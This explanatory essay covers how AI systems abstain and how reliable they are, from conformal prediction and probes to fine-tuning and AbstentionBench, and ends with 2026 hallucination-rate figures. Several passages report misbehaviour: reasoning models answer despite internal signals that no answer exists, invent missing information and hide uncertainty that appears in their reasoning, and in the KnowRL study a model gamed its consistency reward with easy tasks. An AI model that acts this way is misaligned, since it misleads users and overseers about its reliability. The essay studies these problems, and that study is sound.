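Conformal prediction works with any network and gives an actual guarantee. It uses labelled examples that the network didn't train on, and computes a score for each that is higher when the correct label fits the network's output worse, such as one minus the probability the network gave that label. With 999 examples and a target of including the correct label at least 95% of the time, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the method outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the set contains the correct label with probability at least 95%.

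The set of labels that conformal prediction outputs corresponds to the labels that the version space still allows. Conformal prediction doesn't need realizability, which is an advantage over KWIK learning, but it does need inputs from a fixed source. The 95% coverage is also an average over all patients. A method could meet that target by always including the right diagnosis for the 90% of patients with common diseases and including it only half the time for the other 10%.

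A system that answers only when the prediction set has one label can still be wrong often. If the sets are allowed to miss the correct label 5% of the time and the system answers 20% of the time, all the misses could fall among its answers, and a quarter of those answers would be wrong. Conformal abstention therefore controls the *selective risk*, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. It computes a confidence score for each answer and chooses a threshold below which the system says "I don't know".

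Most versions assume that questions come independently from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) removes that assumption. It lets an adversary choose each question in response to the system's earlier answers, but not its current one. After answering, the system learns only whether its answer was right, as from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

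The algorithm chooses a threshold at random in each round, favouring thresholds that have done well so far. It learns about many thresholds at once. If the system answers a question with a confidence score of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed the same answer, so the feedback applies to all of them. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would have made it abstain too. As a result, the number of errors beyond the permitted share grows only on the order of √T over T rounds. For 1,000 possible thresholds, the selective risk can exceed its target by about 2.6 percentage points after 10,000 questions and 0.26 after a million, ignoring constant factors.

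Like a KWIK bound, this guarantee holds against an adversary, but it limits only the error rate. A system with a 5% target that answers a million questions may get 50,000 wrong, and all of those errors could concern the same subject. The number of abstentions also has no fixed limit. If the confidence score is useless, the system may have to abstain on almost every question to meet the target.

### Signals inside language models

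Large language models answer such a wide range of questions that nobody could list the hypotheses their training data allow, but they do carry some information about their own reliability. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other levels. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4, before training to follow instructions, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, and that this training made its calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had found earlier that, with the right prompt, models can estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and that larger models' estimates are better calibrated (cited in Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, *AbstentionBench*, 2025).

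Calibration helps in deciding how far to trust a model's answers in general, but a calibrated model can make any pattern of errors that has the right average. Suppose a model is always right on nine tenths of questions and always wrong on the rest. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which questions it will get wrong.

Researchers also look for signals in a model's internal activity. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activity just before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. Questions far from the probe's decision boundary separate cleanly into those the model can answer and those it can't. Near the boundary, the two groups overlap in what the paper calls a gray zone.

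*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, sometimes answer a problem even when their internal states indicate that it has no solution. Better use of these signals could therefore prevent some errors. But a probe is a classifier trained on past questions, so it provides evidence about similar questions and no guarantee about a question that differs from all of them.

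### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Models answer too readily partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests which count only correct answers penalize abstention and reward confident guessing, an argument that *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) takes up. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 99 points, that chance must be above 99%, and only an infinite penalty, as in KWIK learning, would rule out guessing altogether.

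Another approach is to fine-tune a model on examples where "I don't know" is the desired response. The model learns to imitate the ⊥ answer, but it doesn't test whether the data determine the correct one. It learns which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong and has to generalize from those.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* does this with Llama 3.2-3B, a small model. It collects five answers from the model to each training question and counts the correct ones. Fine-tuning gives more weight to questions the model already answers well. If all five answers are wrong, the training example is the correct answer followed by a marker meaning "I don't know". After training, the model answers every test question and adds the marker to some of its answers. The table compares this method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that only divides questions into known and unknown. The first column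 of percentages is from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the paper's accuracy and precision figures.

| Test | Method | Right answers with the marker | Wrong answers with the marker | Errors among answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 33% |
| HaluEval (general) | New method | 11% | 56% | 54% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 63% |
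| MedQA (medicine) | New method | 22% | 51% | 73% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 21% |
| SciQ (science) | New method | 4% | 22% | 33% |

The new method gives far fewer needless warnings, and on the general test it answers 29.8% of questions correctly, close to the 31.0% of ordinary fine-tuning. It also does better on a combined measure proposed in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*. But it misses many more errors, so an answer without the marker is less reliable than under R-Tuning. For a KWIK learner, the last column would have to be zero, but on two of the three tests, more than half of the new method's unmarked answers are wrong.

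An and colleagues use their probe to choose cleaner training examples, keeping only the quarter of questions farthest from the probe's boundary. They then fine-tune the model on these questions to answer the ones it seems to know and decline the others. They measure reliability with a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well the model answers questions it knew before fine-tuning with how well it declines the rest. With this method, Llama 3 8B scored 77.1 on trivia questions like those it trained on, compared with 74.4 with R-Tuning. The gain carried over to search-engine questions, where it scored 64.0 compared with 58.7.

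On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, the same model scored only 30.7, though R-Tuning scored lower, at 25.4. The model's score was 94.8 for declining and 18.4 for answering. The low score for answering is more informative, because a model that knows few of the answers can score high for declining by declining almost every time. An and colleagues remove the gray zone from the training data, but users will still ask questions that fall in it.

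A model can also be trained without correct answers. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. In its method, a model writes tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. Reinforcement learning rewards the model according to the share of judgments that agree with the majority.

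After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of its judgments' consistency rose from 33.6% to 43.0% (the paper's headline gain of 28% is relative). On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The second result matters more because training rewards agreement, so a model that is wrong about its abilities in all eight judgments gets the full reward. Unlike in enumeration, nothing ensures that any of the agreeing judgments is correct. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too simple or too complex, because the model had begun using them to get easy agreement.

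### Questions that have no answer

A model can have a good reason to abstain even if its knowledge is complete. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question omits. The KWIK protocol does not cover this case because it assumes that every input has a true output.

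AbstentionBench tests such cases with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, while others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Some datasets consist of mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. Another language model judged whether each response abstained. This judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may reflect its errors.

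Among the 20 models, all from 2024 and early 2025, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger versions of Llama did barely better than small ones. These rates are now out of date, but comparisons between versions of the same model still show how training can affect abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information.

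In one of the reasoning models, more time to reason made answers to solvable problems more accurate, but abstention on unsolvable ones stayed the same or got worse. Uncertainty often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the cause is training that rewards definite, checkable answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions, though the team doubts that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

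### How late-2026 models score

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know therefore has a rate near 100%, however much it knows.

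Around the start of November 2026, shortly before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Roughly one in four of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

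Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that always declined to answer would have a rate of 0%.

Developers' own figures need the same care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it kept changing the hallucination rate. Both versions show a large improvement over the older model, but Astra's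 rate halved within hours, which shows how uncertain such a figure can be.

Newer models don't always abstain more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 also abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, giving more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score.
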